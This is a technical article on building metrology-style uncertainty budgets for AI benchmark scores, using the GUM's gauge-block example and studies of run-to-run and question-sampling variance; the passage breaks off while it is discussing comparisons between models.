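# Uncertainty budgets for AI evaluation scores: applying the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement

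## What a benchmark score measures and why it varies

An uncertainty budget is a table in which a laboratory lists the sources of doubt about a measured value, gives each one a size, and combines them into a single figure for the overall doubt. The rules for drawing one up come from the *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (JCGM, 2023), known as the GUM. JCGM, the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (the science of measurement), has eight member organisations, including the International Organization for Standardization and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures. The first version of the guide dates from 1993, and testing and calibration laboratories around the world now follow it.

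AI evaluators also publish measured values. They give an AI system a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and report the share it gets right, often as a single percentage. Judging whether the laboratories' method suits these percentages requires knowing how they are produced, which is easiest to see by following one answer from question to score.

### From question to score

GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four possible answers. Suppose a language model gets 143 of them right, and the evaluator reports 72%. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently of their developers, uses the same benchmark as the running example in *why benchmarking is hard*. GPQA-Diamond is simpler to run than most benchmarks, but competent evaluators still make different choices at every step.

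The chain begins with the item, a single question or task. The 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond could have been 198 others of the same kind. Evaluators also do not always run the whole benchmark. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure problems. Good practice can also reduce the number of items behind a score. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to do so on 70 to 80% of the items, as a rule of thumb, and to take the final score from the 20 to 30% they have kept aside. On GPQA-Diamond, that would leave about 40 to 60 questions for the final score.

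Scores can also vary with the prompt, the text that presents the item to the model. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that evaluators use for GPQA-Diamond. All four use the same questions and answers, but each has a different set-up.

| Library | Text around the question | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Request for the correct answer, then the choices, then an invitation to think step by step | None | 0 |
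| OpenAI's simple-evals | Fixed format for the last line of the reply; instruction to think step by step first | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Question and choices first, then a request for the letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Same fixed last line as simple-evals, no mention of thinking step by step | One sentence telling the model it is a helpful assistant | 0.5 |

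None of the four set-ups is a mistake. A system message is a standing instruction given to the model before the question. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and its minimum is 0.

The prompt reaches the model through a harness, the software that sets the model's instructions, tools and loop of action during a test. (Epoch AI and many others call it a scaffold.) For a multiple-choice question, the harness does little beyond sending the text and collecting the reply. In a programming task it matters a great deal, because it determines which tools the model has for reading files and running code, and when the attempt ends. Epoch AI describes two defensible policies for choosing a harness. An evaluator who wants to compare models can run them all in the same plain harness, such as mini-SWE-agent. One who wants to know the most a model can do needs a leading commercial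 product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Both evaluators will publish their scores under the same benchmark name, even though they used different harnesses.

Then the model makes its attempt, which counts as one run. A second run with identical settings may give a different answer, even at a temperature of 0. NAAIMES traces some of the remaining variation to batching, in which the servers of a provider (the company whose computers run the model) process many requests together. The evaluator can often choose among several providers. Some store the model's internal numbers at reduced precision, and some cap the length of replies. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B needs room for more than 32,000 tokens, or word fragments, to work through GPQA-Diamond properly, and Epoch AI found providers with lower limits. The evaluator must also decide how much reasoning effort to request, how many runs to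 pay for, and what to do when a request fails. When Epoch AI compared providers, it retried a failed question up to three times before marking it wrong. For the results on its public website, it normally waits until no errors remain.

A grader then decides whether the answer is right. For GPQA-Diamond, the grader is usually a short program that searches the reply for a letter in an expected pattern. If the correct answer is C and the model writes "I would go with C" instead of "Answer: C", a strict program marks it wrong, while a looser one accepts it. Programming benchmarks run the model's code against tests. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, uses a second language model to judge correctness, so the evaluator must also choose that model and write its prompt.

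Evaluators must also choose how to combine repeated attempts at the same item. Suppose a model attempts an item five times and succeeds twice. It scores 0.4 if the evaluator averages over attempts, 0 if credit requires most attempts to succeed, and 1 if any success earns credit. NAAIMES points out that these rules measure different things: averaging measures typical performance, while crediting any success measures the chance that at least one of several attempts will succeed.

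### Error, uncertainty and the vocabulary of spread

Metrologists distinguish between "error" and "uncertainty", which people loosely use to mean the same thing. Error is the measured value minus the true value. Suppose the model would average 141 right answers, or 71.2%, over an unlimited number of runs with everything else unchanged. The reported 72.2% then has an error of +1 percentage point. The evaluator cannot know this error, because calculating it requires the true value, which the test was run to estimate.

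JCGM defines uncertainty as the doubt about the true value that remains after the measurement. An evaluator can estimate it from what she knows about the test. A score with a large uncertainty may still have no error, if the run was lucky. More dangerously, a careful evaluator may state a small uncertainty for a score that is badly wrong, because an unnoticed fault, such as incorrect entries in the answer key, shifted every result by the same amount.

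People often compute error against an agreed reference value because the true value is unavailable. The draft fourth edition of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) defines error broadly enough to cover comparison with either value.

The causes of error are also of two kinds, random and systematic. A random effect changes unpredictably from one repetition to the next, so a model might get 141 answers right, then 145, then 143. Averaging the repetitions tends to cancel it out. A systematic effect stays the same. If the grading program rejects four correct answers in every run because they are in lower case, each score is 2 points too low, and so is the average of a thousand scores. An evaluator who discovers the fault can add the 2 points back, but some doubt remains about whether 2 is the right correction.

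The same source of variation can be systematic or random, depending on how the evaluation is run. If an evaluator uses one prompt for all her runs, the effect of its wording is systematic and she can't see it in the results. It shows up as scatter if she draws a new wording for each run.

The remaining terms describe scatter, and one example can illustrate most of them. The evaluator runs the benchmark five times and counts 139, 143, 145, 141 and 147 correct answers, a mean of 143.

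- The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean. The squared distances here add up to 40, and division by 4 (one less than the number of runs, the usual adjustment for a sample) gives 10.
- The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance: 3.2 questions, or 1.6 percentage points. It indicates how far a single run typically strays.
- The *standard error* indicates how far the mean of all five runs typically strays. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs: 1.4 questions, or 0.7 points.
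- A 95% *confidence interval* is a range from a procedure that would capture the long-run average in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. For these five runs, if the scatter follows the bell-shaped normal curve, it extends from 139 to 147 right answers, or 70.2% to 74.2%.
- *Correlation* expresses how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If three prompts give one model 70, 72 and 74% and another model 60, 62 and 64%, the correlation is 1. Each score moves by 4 points and the gap between them stays at 10.

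The interval from 70.2% to 74.2% reflects only what varied among the five runs. The questions, prompt, harness and grader stayed the same, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty from any of them. Five hundred runs would narrow it to less than a third of a percentage point, but the evaluator would still know no more about how the model performs under a different prompt.

### The measurand

Whether that narrow interval is good enough depends on what the evaluator set out to measure. Metrologists call this intended quantity the measurand, and it must be defined precisely enough for its value to be meaningful. The official definition has included intention only since the third edition of the field's vocabulary. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* explains that analysts must therefore work out what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication about the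 result.

The more precise a measurement needs to be, the more detail the definition of the measurand must include. For a steel bar about a metre long, "the length of the bar" is enough for measuring to the millimetre. Because steel expands as it warms, measuring to the micrometre requires a definition that also states the temperature, such as 25 °C, and the pressure. Without the temperature, even a better instrument cannot determine the last digits. The uncertainty that remains because the measurand is not fully specified is called definitional uncertainty.

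"72% on GPQA-Diamond" does not fully specify what was measured. It could mean the model's performance on these 198 questions or on science questions like them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The score could also describe performance under this one prompt or under any prompt a reasonable person might write. On a programming benchmark, a score could refer to performance with this harness or with the best harness anyone could build. Three choices with two options each make eight measurands, and an evaluator could report the same 72% for any of them.

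Whether a source of variation counts as uncertainty depends on which of these measurands the evaluator chooses. The narrowest covers only these questions, under this prompt, in this harness. The choice of questions, prompt and harness then adds no uncertainty, because all three are part of what the evaluator is measuring. Uncertainty comes only from variation between runs and mistakes by the grader. A wider measurand covers questions of this kind under any reasonable prompt. Even with the same observations, the 198 questions are then a sample and the prompt is one of many possible prompts, so both contribute uncertainty.

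If the target is the score under "the best harness," scores from ordinary harnesses fall below it rather than scattering evenly around it. The uncertainty is therefore asymmetric, and averaging over several harnesses would estimate the wrong quantity. The evaluator has to search for a better harness, but tuning its settings on the items used for the final score will inflate that score. NAAIMES therefore calls for separate items for tuning and reporting.

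How wide the measurand should be depends on what the score is for. A developer who wants to know whether yesterday's change damaged a model should hold everything else fixed and measure narrowly. A company choosing a model for laboratory work has little use for that narrow figure, because none of the 198 questions will come up in the work.

Widening the definition of what is measured also never extends it to "scientific ability". Whether test performance fairly represents an ability is a question of validity, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists several kinds of weak validity among the failings of current benchmarks and audits. An uncertainty budget for a test score can be complete without establishing whether the test is valid.

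### Why the GUM might help

The GUM is attractive for AI evaluation mostly because it requires users to define the measurand first and then account for every source of uncertainty that contributes meaningfully, including sources for which they have no repeated observations. JCGM warns that omissions can make results incompatible with one another and lead to wrong decisions. Benchmark reports can be faulted for such omissions. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), scores depend on prompt wording and on the choice of scoring model, and evaluators seldom measure by how much. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for AI evaluation were only beginning to emerge.

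Nothing formally prevents evaluators from applying the GUM to AI benchmark scores. JCGM's concept of measurement includes essentially computational processes and the properties of virtual objects, and the draft vocabulary covers counts and ratios, such as a score of 143 out of 198. However, JCGM also says that measurement involves comparison with a measurement standard, such as a mass of accepted value used to check a shop's scales. AI evaluation has no equivalent, because there is no reference model whose correct score on GPQA-Diamond everyone accepts. An evaluator can use the GUM's methods to account for uncertainty in a score, but she has no standard yet for calibrating the benchmark itself.

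## The GUM method, shown on the calibration of a gauge block

The first users of the GUM, the national measurement laboratories, did have reference standards, but in the 1970s they still had no agreed way to state how far anyone could trust a result. The method they settled on is easiest to follow in a simple physical measurement, such as the guide's own example of finding the length of a small metal block.

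### From INC-1 to the present guide

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, asked the International Bureau to take up the problem with the national laboratories. The Bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 of them, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all of those wanted an international procedure for combining the components of uncertainty into one total, but they did not agree on what it should be. Experts from 11 laboratories met in October 1980 and produced INC-1, a five-paragraph recommendation. The Committee approved it in 1981 and asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write a full guide.

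That guide came out in 1993. The version laboratories now use, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), usually cited as JCGM 100:2008, differs from the 1995 printing only by minor corrections. In 2017 JCGM extended the name GUM to a suite of documents, twelve of them published or planned, with the 2008 text as Part 3. Other parts cover computer simulation, building measurement models, and deciding whether a product meets its specification. JCGM published Part 5, a collection of examples, in July 2026. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), 747 ISO standards refer to the GUM.

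INC-1 departed from two laboratory practices. Laboratories had often deliberately stated a large uncertainty, believing that it must never be too small. They had also treated random and systematic influences as different in nature, combining each group by its own rule and reporting the two results separately. When a customer needed a single number, they combined the two results by a further rule, often one designed to keep the uncertainty large.

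JCGM objects to both habits. Padding costs money because a customer may buy a better instrument than the job requires or scrap good parts. It also spoils later calculations, because a laboratory that builds on someone else's result needs the best estimate of that result's uncertainty and cannot know how much padding to remove.

The division into random and systematic components also fails, because a component can change from random to systematic when someone else uses the result. When a calibration laboratory measures a reference block many times, the readings scatter, which leaves some error in their average. Once the laboratory prints that average on a certificate, the error is fixed, and everyone who uses the block has the same offset. INC-1 therefore classifies components by how analysts estimated their size, with category A for statistical methods and category B for any other means.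 Analysts express both kinds as standard deviations and combine them into the total in the same way.

### The measurement model

A gauge block has two flat, parallel ends, and workshops and laboratories use it as a reference for length. In JCGM's example, a laboratory wants to know the length at 20 °C of a new block, nominally 50 mm long. It also has a standard block of the same nominal length, whose certificate gives 50.000623 mm at 20 °C. The laboratory compares the two in a comparator, an instrument that reads small differences in length. Averaged over five readings, the new block is 215 nanometres longer (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre), so its length is 50.000838 mm. JCGM chose the numbers for teaching, so they need not describe a real block.

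The result took one addition. Its uncertainty takes longer, and the work begins with a measurement model, an equation that expresses the measurand Y through every input that could noticeably affect it:

Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

For the block, the complication is thermal expansion, because the room is only near 20 °C. JCGM's model is:

Y = L + d − L(δα·θ + α·δθ)

L is the certified length of the standard, and d is the measured difference. The new block's temperature differs from 20 °C by θ and from the standard's temperature by δθ. The standard's coefficient of thermal expansion, the fraction by which it lengthens per degree, is α, and the new block's coefficient differs from it by δα.

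Everything after the minus sign corrects for thermal expansion. The correction would be zero if both blocks were at exactly 20 °C, or if they were made of identical material and were at the same temperature, since they would then expand equally. The laboratory has no reason to think that its blocks differ in material or temperature, so its best estimates of δα and δθ are zero, which makes the correction zero too. But the laboratory doesn't know that the two differences are exactly zero, so the budget has to include the correction's uncertainty even though the correction doesn't change the result.

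JCGM requires the analyst to correct the result for every recognised systematic effect that matters at the accuracy required, and to include the uncertainty of each correction as a component of the total. The standard block, for example, is 623 nm longer than its nominal 50 mm. The laboratory uses the certified length rather than ignoring the difference and quoting a wider margin of error, so the only remaining uncertainty in that length is the certificate's 25 nm. JCGM accepts a wider uncertainty in place of a known correction only in very special circumstances.

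By the same rule, an evaluator who discovers a faulty grading program corrects the low score rather than publishing it with a wider interval. An unrecognised effect gets neither a correction nor an entry in the budget.

### Type A and Type B evaluation

Each input now needs a standard uncertainty, u, which is the doubt about its value expressed as a standard deviation.

In a Type A evaluation, the analyst calculates the standard uncertainty u from repeated observations. For the mean of n independent readings with standard deviation s, u = s/√n. The laboratory has only five readings of the new block, too few for a good estimate of s, so it estimates s from 25 earlier comparisons between two standard blocks, which give 13 nm. The mean of the five new readings has a standard uncertainty of 13/√5 = 5.8 nm.

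The formula holds only if the readings are independent repetitions of the whole procedure. If the procedure includes zeroing the instrument, the operator should zero it again before every reading. JCGM also describes measuring a property of a material using only one specimen. The scatter of those readings doesn't reflect differences between specimens, so the analyst must add an uncertainty component for them. Five runs on the same 198 questions are like five readings of one specimen, so the uncertainty of generalized accuracy needs a further component for differences between question sets.

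A Type B evaluation uses any other information: earlier measurements, a manufacturer's specification, a certificate, a handbook, or experience with the instrument. The analyst converts this information into a standard deviation. The standard's certificate gives an expanded uncertainty of 75 nm, which is 3 times the standard uncertainty, so the standard uncertainty is 25 nm.

The comparator's certificate uses an older style of reporting. It lists an uncertainty "due to random errors" of 10 nm at a 95% level of confidence, based on six measurements, and another "due to systematic errors" of 20 nm at three standard deviations. The laboratory can't sensibly combine these numbers directly because they are different multiples of a standard deviation. The multiple for 95% with six measurements is 2.57, so the first standard deviation is 10/2.57 = 3.9 nm, and the second is 20/3 = 6.7 nm. The laboratory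 then treats the two alike and no longer needs the labels "random" and "systematic".

The laboratory can only set limits on the two thermal differences. It judges that the blocks' temperatures differ by no more than 0.05 °C and that their expansion coefficients differ by no more than one millionth per degree. If every value within the limits is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is the limit divided by √3, which gives 0.029 °C and 0.58 millionths per degree.

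"Type A" and "Type B" thus describe how the analyst evaluated an uncertainty, not the kind of error behind it. Either method can be used for a random effect or for the correction of a systematic one. The people who calibrated the comparator got their 10 nm by repeating a measurement, which was a Type A evaluation. The laboratory that reads the figure off the certificate makes a Type B evaluation of the same effect.

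Type A evaluation is not inherently more rigorous than Type B. A standard deviation calculated from ten readings is uncertain by 24%, and one calculated from five readings by 36%. A well-informed judgement may be more reliable, and JCGM regards Type B evaluation as a skill that people learn with practice. The analyst has to avoid counting an effect twice, however. If the temperature had drifted during the five readings, the drift would already have contributed to their scatter, and a separate entry should cover only the part not reflected in the scatter.

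### The law of propagation

Some of the components so far are in nanometres and others are in degrees. To express them all as uncertainties in the length, the analyst multiplies each by a sensitivity coefficient, c, which is the change in Y when the corresponding input changes by one unit and the others stay fixed. This is the partial derivative of f with respect to that input.

For L and d, the coefficient is 1, since an error of 1 nm in either produces an error of 1 nm in the length. For the temperature difference δθ, the coefficient has magnitude L·α, which is 50 mm times 11.5 millionths per degree, or 575 nm per degree. An uncertainty of 0.029 °C in δθ therefore contributes 16.6 nm. For δα, the coefficient is L times the departure from 20 °C, which is only 0.1 °C, so the contribution is small, at 2.9 nm.

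The uncertainty of 0.41 °C in the general temperature of the room contributes nothing at this stage, because its coefficient is L·δα and the estimate of δα is zero. A warmer room lengthens both blocks by the same amount, so the difference between them does not change.

If the inputs are independent, the analyst squares the contributions, adds the squares, and takes the square root. For the block, the squares of the four contributions (25, 9.7, 2.9 and 16.6 nm) add up to about 1,000 nm², so the combined standard uncertainty is 32 nm. Adding the contributions directly would give 54 nm, which would be right only if all four errors always changed the length in the same direction. Independent errors often partly cancel.

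The full law of propagation of uncertainty adds a term for inputs that are not independent:

u²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ r(xᵢ, xⱼ) u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ)

Here y is the estimate of the measurand and the x's are the estimates of the inputs. The first sum runs over the inputs and the second over each pair of inputs. The correlation between xᵢ and xⱼ is r(xᵢ, xⱼ), and the product r(xᵢ, xⱼ) u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) is their covariance.

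The second sum can easily be the larger of the two. In another of JCGM's examples, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors of 1,000 ohms against the same standard resistor, which has a standard uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series to make 10,000 ohms. If the standard is off by 0.1 ohm, all ten resistors are off by 0.1 ohm in the same direction, so the correlations are all 1 and the uncertainty of the total is 1 ohm. An analyst who left out the covariance term would get 0.32 ohm.

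Positive correlation reduces uncertainty when the measurand is a difference, because one sensitivity coefficient is then negative. For the two models whose scores rose and fell together under three prompts, each score has a standard deviation of 2 points and the correlation is 1, so the variance of the gap is 4 + 4 − 2 × 2 × 2 = 0.

Analysts can sometimes remove a correlation by writing the model differently. For the gauge block, JCGM's model contains one block's temperature and the difference between the two blocks' temperatures, and JCGM can reasonably treat these two quantities as independent. A more obvious model would have contained the temperature of each block, but those temperatures rise and fall together because both blocks lie on the same test bed. An analyst who treated them as independent, each uncertain by 0.41 °C, would have calculated an uncertainty of about 330 nm, ten times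 too large.

### The budget

In a note to its definition of an uncertainty budget, JCGM says a budget should include the model, the estimates and their uncertainties, covariances, the type of probability distribution, degrees of freedom, the type of evaluation, and any coverage factor. The budget for the gauge block follows, with the three parts of the measured difference listed beneath it.

| Input | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Evaluation | Contribution to length | Degrees of freedom |
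|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of standard, L | 50.000623 mm | 25 nm | B: certificate, 75 nm ÷ 3 | 25 nm | 18 |
| Measured difference, d | 215 nm | 9.7 nm | Combines the three parts below | 9.7 nm | 25.6 |
| – scatter of readings | | 5.8 nm | A: 13 nm ÷ √5 | (in d) | 24 |
| – comparator, "random" | | 3.9 nm | B: certificate, 10 nm ÷ 2.57 | (in d) | 5 |
| – comparator, "systematic" | | 6.7 nm | B: certificate, 20 nm ÷ 3 | (in d) | 8 |
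| Difference in expansion coefficients, δα | 0 | 0.58 × 10⁻⁶ per °C | B: limits of ±1 × 10⁻⁶, ÷ √3 | 2.9 nm | 50 |
| Difference in temperature, δθ | 0 | 0.029 °C | B: limits of ±0.05 °C, ÷ √3 | 16.6 nm | 2 |
| Expansion coefficient of standard, α | 11.5 × 10⁻⁶ per °C | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per °C | B: limits of ±2 × 10⁻⁶, ÷ √3 | 0 | |
| Departure from 20 °C, θ | −0.1 °C | 0.41 °C | B: reported mean and cycle of the room | 0 | |
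| Length of new block, Y | 50.000838 mm | 32 nm | Law of propagation, no correlations | | 16 |

The combined variance is the sum of the squared contributions, so the largest contribution makes up a disproportionate share of it. The standard's 25 nm accounts for 62% of the variance and the temperature difference for 27%. The measured difference, the only contribution the laboratory can reduce through its own readings, accounts for 9%.

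Taking 500 readings instead of five would nearly eliminate the uncertainty from scatter, but would lower the combined uncertainty only from 31.7 to 31.1 nm. Buying a standard with half the uncertainty would lower it to 23 nm. The laboratory can use the budget in this way to decide which component to work on, in this case the standard rather than the readings. In AI evaluation, the variation between benchmark runs is likewise the easiest component to shrink, but whether more runs are worth the money depends on how large the other components are.

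Because large components dominate the total, the method also tolerates errors in small ones. If the expansion coefficients contributed 5.8 nm instead of the analyst's estimate of 2.9 nm, the total would rise by less than half a nanometre. She can estimate small components roughly and should save her effort for the large ones. An error in the standard's 25 nm, or the omission of a large component, would change the total much more.

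### Degrees of freedom and the coverage factor

The combined standard uncertainty, u, is all that another laboratory needs to use the block in its own measurements. For trade, regulation or safety, people usually want an interval that very probably contains the value. The analyst multiplies u by a coverage factor, k, to get the expanded uncertainty, U, and the interval runs from y − U to y + U. When the possible values of the measurand approximately follow the normal curve and u is well known, as is often the case, k = 2 gives a level of confidence of about 95%, and k = 3 about 99%.

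The 32 nm is itself an estimate, though, and the less reliable it is, the larger k has to be. Degrees of freedom measure how reliable a standard uncertainty is. For the mean of n readings, there are n − 1. For a Type B component, the analyst judges how far off u could be, as a fraction of u, and divides 0.5 by the square of that fraction. The laboratory trusts its limits on the temperature difference only to within 50%, which gives 0.5/0.5² = 2 degrees of freedom. It trusts its limits on the expansion coefficients to within 10%, which gives 50.

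The Welch–Satterthwaite formula merges these into effective degrees of freedom, ν, for the combined uncertainty:

ν = u⁴(y) / Σ [uᵢ⁴(y) / νᵢ]

Each uᵢ(y) is one input's contribution in nanometres, and νᵢ is its degrees of freedom. The formula gives 16.7 degrees of freedom for the block, which JCGM rounds down to 16. A table of the t-distribution, which resembles the normal curve but has wider tails for small samples, gives k = 2.92 for 99% confidence at 16 degrees of freedom. The expanded uncertainty is 2.92 × 32 = 93 nm, and the laboratory reports a length of (50.000838 ± 0.000093) mm, along with the combined standard uncertainty, the level of confidence and k. At 95%, k would be 2.12 and U would be 68 nm.

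A component whose uncertainty is poorly known lowers the effective degrees of freedom, which raises the expanded uncertainty. The temperature difference accounts for 27% of the variance but 63% of the sum in the formula's denominator. If the laboratory knew the limits on that difference to within 10%, the effective degrees of freedom would rise to 42 and the expanded uncertainty would fall to about 86 nm, although the combined standard uncertainty would stay at 32 nm.

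The GUM requires the report to state k, because without it the next laboratory can't convert the interval back to a standard uncertainty. This laboratory could recover 25 nm from the standard's certificate because the certificate stated that k was 3, and the next can divide 93 nm by 2.92. The GUM also avoids calling the result a confidence interval. In statistics, that term has a specific meaning that requires, among other things, every component to come from a Type A evaluation. An interval that rests partly on judgement requires a broader definition of probability, as a degree of belief, and metrologists have argued about that definition since the GUM adopted it.

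### What the method takes for granted

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and the gauge block does not fully meet one of them. The law of propagation replaces the model with a straight-line approximation around the estimates. In that approximation the room's temperature has no effect, because the estimated difference in expansion coefficients is zero. If the true difference is not zero, which is possible, the temperature does matter. The uncertainties of these two inputs multiply to give another 11.7 nm, more than the readings and the comparator contribute together. JCGM adds this term at the end of the example, which raises the combined uncertainty from 32 to 34 nm and makes the 93 nm interval slightly too narrow. Monte Carlo simulation is available for models that curve more strongly, and ISO's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2026), an amendment on non-linear models, now supplements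 the guide.

The method also needs a well-defined measurand, and "the length of the block at 20 °C" is precise enough at the level of nanometres. Correlations between the inputs are harder to establish. JCGM lets an analyst treat a covariance as zero when she has too little information to evaluate it, but if the inputs share a source of error, as the resistors did, the resulting uncertainty can be badly wrong. An evaluator who averages scores from ten benchmarks, all marked by the same AI grader, may have this problem. If the grader is too lenient by the same amount on each, averaging does not reduce the error.

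The coverage factor relies on the combined result being roughly normally distributed. This assumption is usually reasonable when many components of similar size contribute, but less so when one component with hard limits dominates. The interval can then include values that the analyst believes are impossible. The budget does not cover blunders in recording or analysing data.

The hardest requirement to meet is the measurement model. Physics supplies the equation for thermal expansion, but no theory predicts how far a benchmark score will move when someone rewords the prompt. JCGM allows an analyst to find a sensitivity coefficient by experiment, changing one input while holding the others constant and recording the change in the result. It also accepts a very simple model, in which the result is the observed average plus a correction that is estimated at zero but has its own uncertainty.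 In its example, the average of a voltmeter's readings has a standard uncertainty of 12 microvolts, the manufacturer's specification adds a correction of zero with an uncertainty of 8.7 microvolts, and the combined uncertainty is 15 microvolts. An evaluator can write a score in the same form, with separate corrections for the prompt, the grader, and other sources of uncertainty.

An AI evaluator can observe directly much of what a metrologist has to calculate, provided that she varies the inputs. JCGM notes that if a laboratory could vary every input to a measurement, it could find the uncertainty by statistics alone. Laboratories use a model because they rarely have the time and resources to do this. For an AI evaluator, trying a new prompt or adding a second grader takes some computing time and a little work.

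## Choice of questions and repeated runs: NIST's study of 22 language models

Evaluators can study variation across runs and questions more directly than other sources of variation, because every benchmark contains many questions and they can repeat runs. In February 2026 Keller and colleagues analysed both sources for NIST, the US standards institute. They tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages), and distinguished benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

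On GPQA-Diamond, a model's benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy were about equal. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, shows wider uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

### Two standard errors for one score

When n questions each count as right or wrong and the score is p, the usual standard error is

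√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 85% on 198 questions, this gives 2.5 percentage points. The formula is old, but AI developers have seldom used it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) presents the formula for AI evaluators, with its extensions to repeated runs, related questions and comparisons between models.

The formula treats the questions as random draws from a much larger population. Suppose that the model always gets 153 of the 198 questions right, always gets 15 wrong, and gets the other 30 right half the time. It averages 168 right answers, or 85%. If the evaluator repeats the run, only the results on those 30 questions can change, so the total typically varies by 2.7 questions, or 1.4 points. The usual formula gives 5 questions, or 2.5 points. That is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts the fixed differences between easy and hard questions as noise. It is right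 for generalized accuracy because a new set of 198 questions might contain 10 or 20 that the model always gets wrong, which would change the score.

In *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) describes an extreme case where a model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Every run scores exactly 50%, so benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty, but the usual formula gives an uncertainty of 3.6 points for 198 problems.

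To separate the two effects, let pᵢ be the model's chance of answering question i correctly in one run. The between-item variance, σ_b², is the variance of the pᵢ across questions. The within-item variance, σ_w², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is largest for questions that the model gets right half the time. The two always add up to p(1 − p). In the example they are about 0.09 and 0.0375, and their sum is 0.1275, or 0.85 × 0.15. With R runs of every question, the squared standard uncertainties are:

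- generalized accuracy: σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nR)
- benchmark accuracy: σ_w²/(nR)

| 198 questions, score of 85% | 1 run | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized accuracy | 2.5 points | 2.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.4 points | 0.4 points | 0 |

The example is invented, but its variances are realistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on 99 recent programming problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84%, with a between-item variance of 0.088 and a within-item variance of 0.048.

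### What more runs can buy

Ten runs take ten times as much computing as one and lower the uncertainty of generalized accuracy only from 2.5 to 2.2 points. Four times as many questions, run once each, would lower it to 1.3. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their data. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one, because on about 80% of the problems, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition could help more at higher temperatures, where answers vary more.

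Good new questions are expensive, however, so repeating runs on existing questions can still be a better use of the budget. Zhou and colleagues give the most economical number of runs per question as √(σ_w²c_q/(σ_b²c_r)), where c_q is the cost of a new question and c_r is the cost of one run on one question. In the 198-question example, ten runs are best if a new question costs as much as 240 runs. On the programming problems, repetition became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a run.

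If an evaluator pools the 1,980 answers from ten runs as though they were independent, the usual formula gives 0.8 points, which is too small for generalized accuracy and too large for benchmark accuracy. With five runs per problem, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. In their simulations, pooled intervals with a nominal 95% coverage contained the generalized accuracy only 60 to 72% of the time.

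Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make runs agree, unless the lower temperature is what the evaluator wants to study. In his example, a model's probabilities of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each probability becomes 0 or 1. This eliminates the within-item variance but triples the between-item variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and more runs can no longer reduce the total variance.

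To estimate the within-item variance, an evaluator needs at least two runs and should keep the result for every question. For each question, she multiplies the share of runs answered correctly by the share answered wrongly, then by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of runs, and averages the results over the questions. Many evaluators instead take the standard deviation of a few overall scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the two methods for 100 questions answered five times each. The estimate of run variance from the five overall scores has about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. In the GUM's terms, the question-level method has many more degrees of freedom, and it requires no extra runs.

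### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the evaluator draws each question independently. Many benchmarks instead contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or one question translated into ten languages. A model that misreads the passage may get every question in the group wrong.

To account for correlation between questions in the same group, the evaluator adds the covariance term from the law of propagation to the ordinary squared standard error. She first multiplies the deviations (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) for every pair of different questions in the same group, where sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. She counts each pair in both orders, sums the products over all groups, and divides by n². When scores within a group rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the uncertainty grows.

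Miller calculated both versions of the standard error for Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. An evaluator who reports only the total number of questions can therefore make a benchmark look far more precise than it is.

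### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, their scores share the luck of the selection. The standard uncertainty of the gap between them is

√(u_A² + u_B² − 2r·u_A·u_B)

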